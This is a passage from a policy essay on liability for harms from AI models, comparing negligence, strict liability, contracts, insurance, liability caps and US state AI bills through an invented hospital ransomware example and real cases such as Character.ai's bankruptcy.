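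If juries do judge releases, negligence can also cover the $1 billion attack. Withholding the model would give up $5.8 million of benefits and prevent an average loss of $10 million, so the release was negligent by Hand's formula. But a jury would have to estimate the benefits to everyone who used the model, which is much harder than deciding whether a filter was missing.

### If the hospital cannot prove its case

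In the example so far, victims always win when they should. In practice, the hospital may never find out which model the criminal used. Suppose it can prove the model's role only 60% of the time.

| Yearly profit after expected damages | With the safeguards | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Negligence | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |

Under strict liability, the developer now releases the model without the safeguards. The safeguards cost $2 million but save the developer only $1.8 million, because it would have escaped many of the claims anyway. Under negligence, the developer installs them because they protect it from liability altogether.

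Weil could fairly object that the table treats both kinds of case as equally easy to win. He argues that strict liability is simpler for courts because they do not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. If having to prove carelessness cut the hospital's chance of winning from 60% to less than 50%, the developer would skip the safeguards under negligence too.

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and find a careful company negligent. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts could make even a negligence rule too discouraging. Ignoring legal costs, the developer in the example would withdraw its model only if it expected to lose more than 80% of the cases in which it had been careful. A company with a smaller profit would withdraw at a lower percentage.

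### Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, would leave most of these risks to contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms between an AI company and each business customer, with prices based on the risk. The company might promise a florist generous compensation for mistakes and offer a hospital much less. The contracts could include payments to bystanders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, companies that took part would be protected from tort claims.

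Ball argues that American innovation has often depended on limited liability, and gives COVID vaccines and rocket launches as examples. He also thinks contracts would pay injured customers more predictably than lawsuits, which he compares to a casino. He does not intend contracts to cover catastrophes on their own.

Contracts suit disputes between an AI company and an honest customer, such as a business whose files a coding assistant deletes. Both sides chose to deal with each other, and the customer can pay more for better protection. In the hospital example, however, the user is a criminal who will agree to any terms. The hospital has no dealings with the developer or the deployer, and neither earns anything by promising to compensate it. If the law also protected the developer from tort claims, the developer would skip the safeguards, as it would with no liability, and leave the hospital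 with an average loss of $4 million.

Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every contract to provide full compensation for harmed third parties. But the developer would then pay for misuse even if it had been careful, which amounts to strict liability.

A reader of Hyperdimensional similarly objected that somebody must bear the loss when a careless developer injures a stranger, and that leaving it with the stranger is also a policy choice. Ball replied that AI safety advocates focus too much on injured bystanders, whose cases he suspects are fairly rare. He wants tort law to have only a narrow role because he does not trust random judges and juries with highly technical decisions. That may be a reason to replace juries with experts, but it does not show that the developer should pay nothing.

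### Looking for danger and reporting it

A developer can only fix dangers it knows about. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage it from looking for them, because testing creates evidence that could be used against it. If a developer finds that its model can write dangerous exploits, the test report may later help the hospital prove that the model caused the attack. The report would also show that the developer knew of the danger, which might lead a jury to award punitive damages.

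Makers of chemicals and other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can demand tests and disclosure from them. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies, so the public depends on them to discover the risks.

Under strict liability, a developer pays whether or not it was careless, so a report showing that it knew of the danger matters less. Van der Merwe and colleagues listed strict liability in 2024 as a possible remedy for certain risks, but Ramakrishnan, one of them, now doubts that it would do enough. Knowledge of the danger could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also give companies a stronger reason to avoid producing evidence that their model caused the harm, since that evidence might be all a victim needed to win.

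Strict liability can lead a developer to choose a more dangerous release if the harm it causes is harder to trace. Suppose a developer would earn the same profit from a hosted or an open-weight release, but open release doubles the remaining risk of a $100 million harm from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that victims can always trace harm to a hosted model, but can trace it to an open one only a fifth of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $1 million for the hosted version and $0.4 million for the open one, so it chooses the open release. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the hosted version. If a jury would consider the open release careless, the developer expects to pay $0.4 million for it, and so has a reason to choose the hosted version.

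Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good records reduce a responsible developer's liability because it can use them to show a court that it took care. They cite research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can lower its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also say that strict documentation rules have not stifled innovation in aviation software. The incentive to keep records works well for a company that finds a problem and fixes it, but badly for one that finds a serious problem, cannot fix it cheaply and wants to release the model anyway. That company has the most reason not to create records, even though its records would be the most useful to the public.

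Lawsuits can also expose dangers. To prove negligence, victims have to investigate what the company knew, and Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds showing that private lawsuits helped to start some car recalls. He also cites studies in which bad publicity from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the damages did. Pure strict liability would give victims less reason to investigate, though they would still do so if they wanted punitive damages.

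Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make a developer that loses a case pay extra if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent experts to look. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. Under such a rule, a company's lawyers could no longer treat skipping a test as the safe choice. He still doubts that changes to liability alone would be enough.

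### Evidence from other industries

Ball said that a wide empirical literature casts serious doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions, but he named no studies. The research is mixed. Much of it finds that liability does change behaviour, though sometimes the victims' behaviour rather than the companies'.

Users may take less care when a manufacturer can be held liable for accidents. In 1994, the US Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age limit to estimate the law's effect. They found that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners flew less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often, apparently because the manufacturer was no longer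 likely to pay for an accident. But a manufacturer can do little to redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so the study provides little evidence about how liability affects new designs.

In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over careless treatment but their family members could. They also studied what happened when some of these hospitals closed and patients moved to civilian ones, where everyone could sue. They estimated that hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits does little for patients. But a 2022 study by Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually rose in five states that capped damages for pain and suffering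 between 2003 and 2005.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in all American states from 1970 to 1998. Some states had adopted no-fault laws, which limit injured people's right to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths. Their result concerns drivers, not carmakers, but it is some evidence that people take more care when they might have to pay.

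The closest historical comparison between negligence and strict liability comes from workers' compensation, which American states adopted in the early twentieth century. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after states replaced negligence with workers' compensation, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. A likely explanation is that factory owners could put guards on machines and watch their workers, while miners were scattered underground, where supervision was expensive. Mine owners may therefore have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them.

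If that explanation is right, strict liability should work better for hosted models, which developers can still supervise, than for open-weight models. But this is an analogy, and none of these studies tested a rule that made a company pay for a customer's crime.

### Deterring users

Most users are not criminals, and liability can influence them much as it influences companies. A security firm that would have to pay for a break-in has an incentive to limit what its AI agent can access and to monitor it. Its contract with the deployer and the prospect of losing its account can strengthen that incentive.

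A $100 million judgment means little to a ransomware criminal who has no money or whose assets the court can't find. The threat of prison matters more, but only if he thinks he might be caught. In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence does.

An example with invented numbers helps compare other measures. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of collecting a $2 million ransom, an expected gain of $200,000. The attack costs him $20,000. He also has a 1% chance of going to prison, which he would pay $2 million to avoid, and this adds an expected cost of $20,000. His expected profit is $160,000.

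| Change | Criminal's expected profit |
|---|---|
| None | $160,000 |
| Courts double the sentence, and he minds it twice as much | $140,000 |
| Good backups halve the chance that the hospital pays | $60,000 |
| The model refuses, and he has to buy an exploit for $150,000 | $10,000 |

A criminal who lives in a country that will not extradite him doesn't risk prison, but his victims' backups and an AI model's refusal to help him still reduce his profit by the same amounts. Making the developer liable is therefore a partial substitute for punishing him, since a court that cannot reach him may be able to reach the company whose safeguards raise his costs. The substitute fails if he can get an equally good exploit free from an open-weight model.

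Police can also make crime harder and riskier for a criminal without arresting him. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, froze its cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that victims could use to recover their files. The group was back online within days. Three months later, American prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running it, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. He might never stand trial, but the charges make travel riskier for him, and sanctions make it harder for victims to pay him legally.

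## Who pays when the harm exceeds what the responsible company owns?

In the hospital example so far, the developer could pay any damages a court awarded. Many AI companies could not pay $100 million. A court can take what a company owns, but shareholders normally lose only the money they invested, so the victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects deterrence. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) summarises his point that such a company disregards any liability beyond its assets.

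The safeguards in the example cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 4% to 1%. Suppose the developer's assets, A, are worth less than $100 million. Under strict liability it expects to pay 4% of A without the safeguards and 1% of A with them. The safeguards save it 3% of A, so it buys them only if A is above about $67 million. Under negligence the safeguards remove its liability and save it 4% of A, so it buys them if A is above $50 million.

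A lack of assets also changes which companies stay in business. When the developer had to pay full damages under strict liability, it withdrew its model because the remaining risk cost more than its $0.8 million profit. A developer that owns less than $80 million expects to pay less than that profit, so it keeps selling.

| Developer's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
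| $20 million | Sells without the safeguards | Sells without the safeguards |
| $60 million | Sells without the safeguards | Sells with the safeguards |
| $75 million | Sells with the safeguards | Sells with the safeguards |
| $90 million | Withdraws the model | Sells with the safeguards |

A negligence rule therefore deters some companies that are slightly too poor for strict liability to deter, provided that victims can prove carelessness. Neither rule deters the company with $20 million, and after an attack the hospital would recover at most a fifth of its loss.

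### Who cannot pay

Most users own far too little for the threat of paying damages to deter them much. Suppose a freelance security tester who owns $200,000 could spend $5,000 on monitoring an AI agent and so remove a 1% chance that it does $100 million of damage. The monitoring would prevent an average loss of $1 million but save the tester only $2,000, because the tester can lose no more than $200,000. Insurance does not solve this problem for criminal users, because liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

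Start-ups can cause harm far out of proportion to their size. Amir and colleagues give the example of a small company that sells AI legal advice. The company can serve thousands of people at little cost, and a systematic error could harm so many of them that the company's assets would cover only a fraction of the claims.

Publishers of open-weight models range from volunteers to companies as large as Meta, so only some could pay. But tracing the harm to the model may be a bigger obstacle than collecting the money. If victims can prove the model's role only a fifth of the time, as in the earlier comparison with hosted models, safeguards worth $2 million a year would save even a rich publisher no more than $0.8 million.

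The largest laboratories could easily pay for the hospital attack. Insurers who specialise in AI put these companies' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars, and possibly the hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Those insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, but even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $40 million a year to halve a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The precaution would prevent an average loss of $50 million a year. But the company can lose only $500 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $25 million, and it would skip it. In reality the company would have even less to lose, because much of its market value is expected future profit, which might vanish after a catastrophe before victims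 could collect it.

### Character's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia and other families sued, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It used Chapter 11, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Press reports and the company both cite litigation as part of the reason. The company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists "potential litigation related liabilities" and high costs among the reasons the company could not bring in enough cash.

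Litigation was probably not the main cause of Character's bankruptcy. The company also said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and in 2025 it spent about $10 million a month on computing alone. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy by adding costs and making investors and buyers nervous.

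Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company had about 12 million active users and estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Buyers have since made offers close to the bottom of that range. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app, plus non-cash items that bring its bid to $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. The cash totals $44.7 million. In the invented example, a developer with only that much would not have bought the safeguards under either rule.

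Character asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Broadly, the buyers would get the technology and customers without the old lawsuits, and people with claims would have to share the proceeds with suppliers and other creditors. Those with claims include Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which had both sued Character earlier in the year, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company hopes to settle all the legal claims together. A judge still had to approve the sales, and on 3 December state attorneys general asked to delay the hearing by a week, as Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

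### Compulsory insurance and the insurers' retreat

A government could make AI companies buy liability insurance, as most American states do with drivers. In the hospital example, a fair premium for $100 million of cover under strict liability would be $4 million a year without the safeguards and $1 million with them. Even a developer with no assets would then install the safeguards, because they cost $2 million and cut its premium by $3 million.

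This works only if the insurer knows whether a developer has the safeguards. If it charges every developer the same, the safeguards again only add to a developer's costs. The policy must also be large enough. With a $50 million policy, the safeguards would cut the premium by only $1.5 million, so a developer with no other assets would do without them.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it.

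Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim, can expect about ten claims a year and set its prices accordingly. If a single flaw in one widely used model could make all 1,000 claim at once, the insurer might collect premiums for decades and then go bankrupt. Insurers call such linked losses accumulation losses, and RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause them across different kinds of insurance.

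Many insurers are responding by excluding AI from the policies businesses already have. A commercial general liability policy is the standard cover for injuries to outsiders, such as a customer who slips on a wet floor. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The count covers forms filed with regulators, so it does not show how many customers' policies contain them.

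National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard insurance exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the last removes it for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. If the company that sold the coding assistant had the broadest exclusion in its policy, its insurer would probably refuse to pay for the patient's injury. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

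Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it, and a few insurers sell policies written for AI. Bloomberg Law describes some of the new policies as covering only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others as excluding "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and developers admit that they cannot fully explain or control what their models do, so these terms could exclude the risks the buyer was worried about.

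### When an insurer acts as an inspector

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can test a model before selling a policy, charge less if the filters are better, or refuse cover to a company that doesn't check its customers. Insurers already often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which Hindustan Times calls a de facto audit. Amir and colleagues want to go further with AI legal advice. They propose that insurers monitor the system continuously and base premiums and deductibles (the part of each loss that the customer pays) on its measured performance.

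Legal advice suits this arrangement because mistakes are fairly frequent and similar, so an insurer can learn which precautions reduce them. Large attacks by criminals are rare, and an insurer can infer little from a model's error rate about what a determined attacker could get out of it. The evidence that premiums depend on safeguards is therefore stronger for model errors than for misuse.

A low policy limit further weakens the insurer's interest in reducing harm. With a $50 million limit, the insurer pays the same for an attack that causes $50 million in damage as for one that causes $50 billion. It will therefore care about precautions that make attacks less common, but not about those that keep a large attack from becoming catastrophic. It also won't spend $1 million inspecting a company that pays $500,000 in premiums, because writing an exclusion is cheaper.

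Some of the largest AI companies buy insurance partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has looked at the risk. That reassurance has some value, but how much depends on how thorough the inspection was and how much the insurer stands to lose. Developers often change their models and filters, so an inspection made when the policy began may soon be out of date.

### Punitive damages before a catastrophe

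Weil proposes punitive damages for risking a catastrophe, partly to address harms that no insurer would cover. A company would pay these damages before any catastrophe happened, while it was still in business.

But a punitive award can be more than the company owns. In Weil's example of a clinical trial, the extra damages came to $2 billion. A leading AI laboratory could pay that. A start-up with $20 million could lose no more than that, so the threat of a $2 billion award would deter it no more than the threat of a $20 million one. When a company is liquidated, American bankruptcy law also generally puts punitive damages behind ordinary debts.

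Insurance might cover what the company cannot pay, but some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, because the punishment would then fall on the insurer. That rule may be a mistake for Weil's purpose, because an insurer that had to pay such awards would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before setting its price, and its customers would face that price straight away. The insurer could also decide that the risk was too hard to estimate and refuse to sell coverage.

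### Collecting from the defendant with money

A court can also let victims collect from whichever careless defendant can pay. Suppose the patient's damages are $5 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. If the criminal has nothing, the patient gets $1.5 million, and if the deployer is bankrupt as well, she gets $0.5 million. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $5 million from the developer, which could then try to recover the other defendants' shares.

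Many states have rules in between. Some impose joint liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault, which would not help this patient. Others divide the share of a defendant who can't pay among the rest. A California court did this in proportion to fault in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), so two defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the damages. Under that method, the developer would pay a third of the patient's loss and the deployer two thirds.

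Joint liability gives a rich developer a reason to care about who builds products on its model. It might require start-ups to carry insurance, or refuse to supply those with no safeguards. But a company with a small share of the fault can end up paying for all the harm, which seems unfair and encourages lawyers to add the richest company they can to every lawsuit. Developers might also stop supplying small deployers, including careful ones.

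### Mock jurors and the blame for AI

How much a victim recovers under any of these rules depends on how jurors divide the fault. They cannot assign a share to the AI system, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise have placed on it. They recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

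Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned a pair of rules on who pays, chosen at random from a set that included joint and several liability. They gave a third answer while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

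In the first round, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases gave the AI system some of the fault, across 97 answers. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave all or nearly all of it to the deployer in only about a quarter of those answers. In the other 71 (73%), some went to the victim, the user or both. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would then recover at most $75,000, instead of $90,000 if the deployer had taken on the AI system's share.

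The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should answer for everything the AI system did. If the other parties' shares had instead grown in proportion, the victim and the user would also have received some of the blame. Compared with that proportional split, blame moved towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The 27% figure is the better measure of whether people treat deployers leniently.

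Learning the payment rules had little effect on participants' answers. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. In one case, a participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which saved the victim's claim, and gave no new reason. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect, although pooling them showed a small shift of about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour.

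Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to people and companies who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich defendant. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The rule would protect victims when jurors shift blame from the deployer to a user with no money. It would not help in the 23 answers where participants shifted blame only to the victim. The participants also decided alone, from short descriptions, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors. All four cases concerned unintentional wrongs, so they provide little evidence of how a jury would divide fault between a careless company and a ransomware criminal. The proposed rule would not cover that case either.

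### The nuclear industry's pool

In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a fraction of what a reactor accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined $60 million of private insurance with up to $500 million from the government and capped liability for an accident at the total. Later amendments replaced the government's share for commercial reactors with money from the industry.

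The system now has two layers. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each large plant. If an accident costs more, the owner of every such reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15 billion. Beyond this, Congress has promised to consider further help but has not committed to any sum.

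Because operators share the bill, each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. In 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though probably more because of that year's accident at Three Mile Island and the fear of stricter regulation than because of the pool. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. The second layer has never been used, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

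Kierans and colleagues credit the arrangement with ensuring that victims would be paid quickly, but point out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Operators also remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate, which is close to the claim against the developer in the hospital case. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI laboratories might similarly accept strict documentation and federal certification in return for a cap on liability.

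A cap on liability weakens incentives in the same way as a shortage of assets. If the law limited the hospital's claim to $50 million, a developer worth billions would have no more reason to install the safeguards than one that owned only $50 million. The cap therefore has to be high, or an inspector has to make developers install the safeguards.

An AI pool would also be harder to run than a nuclear one, because reactors are easy to count, they stay where they are, and a regulator can shut them down. A pool of five laboratories, each promising $10 billion, would raise $50 billion, but it would leave out foreign publishers of open-weight models. One attack might ruin several members at once if they had all overlooked the same weakness.

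Some industry officials have called for the US government to provide a backstop for AI companies' liabilities, according to Hindustan Times. Terrorism insurance offers another precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies, much as they now exclude generative AI. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer the cover again, and in return the government agreed to share very large losses. Insurers still pay the first part of any loss, so they have some reason to inspect what they insure. A backstop that cost AI companies nothing and paid from the first dollar would remove that reason and leave taxpayers to cover the losses. The government could instead charge each developer according to its safeguards, but it would need staff who could judge them.

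## How do legislators combine liability with safety duties?

Jurors and insurers find it hard to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. A legislature can help by writing safety duties into a statute and deciding how much a breach, or a good inspection result, should count when an injured person sues. It can also protect developers from lawsuits, with or without requiring safety work in return. The table lists the main legal devices and how each would affect the hospital patient's claim against the developer.

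| Device | Effect on the patient's claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty whose breach proves fault | If the developer broke the statute, she need not prove separately that it was careless | California's presumption against people who break safety laws |
| Safe harbour | She loses, or has a harder case, if the developer met set conditions | Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches |
| Audit as evidence | The jury hears about the audit and decides what it is worth | California's SB 813 |
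| Ban on a defence | The developer cannot use one particular argument | California's AB 316 |
| Cap or immunity | She recovers less, or nothing, even if the developer was careless | The nuclear industry's cap |
| Preemption | Federal law overrides the state law behind her claim | The federal statute that protects gun sellers |

When breaking a law proves fault, lawyers call it "negligence per se". California courts presume that someone who broke a safety law was careless if the breach caused the injury, the law aimed to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group it protects. The presumption applies to a driver who hits a pedestrian while speeding, but not to one whose only offence was an expired licence, because the expiry did not cause the collision. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable person would have done the same.

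A safe harbour rewards a company for precautions it may have no legal duty to take. Ohio gives companies a defence against tort claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised standard. A hospital could use this defence if patients sued it after a hacker stole their records. Texas adopted a version of the knife argument in its 2025 AI law, under which a company is not liable merely because somebody else used its system in a way the law prohibits. But only the state's attorney general can sue under that law, so it does not change ordinary tort claims.

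### The bill California rejected

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The phrase "materially enabling" would have extended this duty to misuse by customers.

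Only the attorney general could have sued over a breach of that duty. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a first violation involving a $100 million training run could have cost $10 million. The patient could not have sued under the bill, but the bill would not have affected her ordinary negligence claim.

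State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law. If he was right, the bill mostly set out in advance what a court might otherwise require after a disaster, and let the state act before anyone was harmed. Opponents shared Howard's worry about modified copies of open-weight models. In August 2024, Wiener met some of the objections by removing the perjury penalty that Howard had criticised and replacing the requirement for "reasonable assurance" with one for reasonable care.

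The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Anthropic said after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, and said that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. His objection is a good one for specialised models but weaker for general-purpose models, whose dangerous abilities have so far tended to appear first in the most expensive ones.

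### A banned excuse and a published promise

California then passed narrower laws. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person.

AB 316 would do little for the hospital's patient, because it lets the developer blame the criminal. It matters more when an agent does something nobody asked for. If a security tester's agent entered a hospital's network by mistake, neither the tester nor the developer could avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. The patient would still have to prove that one of them was careless.

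SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups complained that it would add to a patchwork of state rules.

Although SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, it may help people who sue for negligence. If a company promised to review suspicious accounts and didn't, the patient's lawyer can cite that promise as a standard the company failed to meet. The patient might also claim that breaking the framework is negligence per se. That would be difficult, because SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one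 incident. It was probably not written to prevent harms like one delayed ambulance, though it might cover an attack that stopped treatment in a hundred hospitals.

The law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, so the company can lower its risk of breaking the law by making fewer and vaguer commitments. Outside inspectors could help, provided that someone oversees them.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

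Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submitted to inspection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how successive versions changed that proposal. At first, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify models, after checking those bodies' plans for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to rebut the presumption.

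Such a presumption might have had little formal effect, since anyone suing for negligence must already prove carelessness. Its practical effect could have been larger, because jurors would have heard that the law presumed the company to be careful, and lawyers paid only if they win might have turned the patient away.

Supporters, including the non-profit Fathom, wanted expert private bodies to set standards faster than a state agency could. A company would know beforehand what was expected of it and would have a reason to invite inspectors in. This also partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from testing their models, since a test that led to a certificate would help the company in court.

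The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays the certifier. Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. A certificate, like an insurer's inspection, may also soon be out of date. The injured person then has a weaker claim because of a judgement by a body she had no part in choosing.

In the earlier examples, the developer's safeguards cost $2 million a year, and without them it can expect to pay $4 million in damages under negligence. Suppose a lax certifier would approve the model without them. If the certificate were a complete defence, the developer would save the $2 million and leave the hospital with an average loss of $4 million. If a jury could find the developer negligent despite the certificate, buying the safeguards would be cheaper as long as the developer expected to lose more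 than half of its cases without them.

A later amendment dropped the presumption and replaced the attorney general's certifiers with "independent verification organizations", which a new state commission would choose. Lawmakers then gave the job of choosing them to an existing agency. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. SB 1047 used almost the same words about a developer's safety plan. SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards does not create liability by itself. Auditors must be independent of the company they assess, and they can charge market rates but can't make their fee depend on the result. The state can develop grounds for removing an auditor, such as conflicts of interest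 or false statements.

For the patient, this is probably close to what a court would have done anyway, because jurors normally hear about industry standards. The developer can be sure that its audit will carry some weight, and the patient can still try to show that the audit was shallow or out of date. One gap is that the clause covers the fact that an audit took place but not its findings, which the patient would want to see if the developer cited the audit to the jury.

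*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for choosing auditors, so the clause may have little practical effect before then.

### New York, Illinois and mass harm

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 directly addressed harm caused by criminal users. It attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented the harm. The legislature thus wrote a test much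 like proximate cause into an AI bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New Yorkers injured by misuse must still rely on ordinary tort law.

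Illinois considered two very different approaches in 2026. SB 315 is a frontier-safety law that adds outside audits. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that such rules reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

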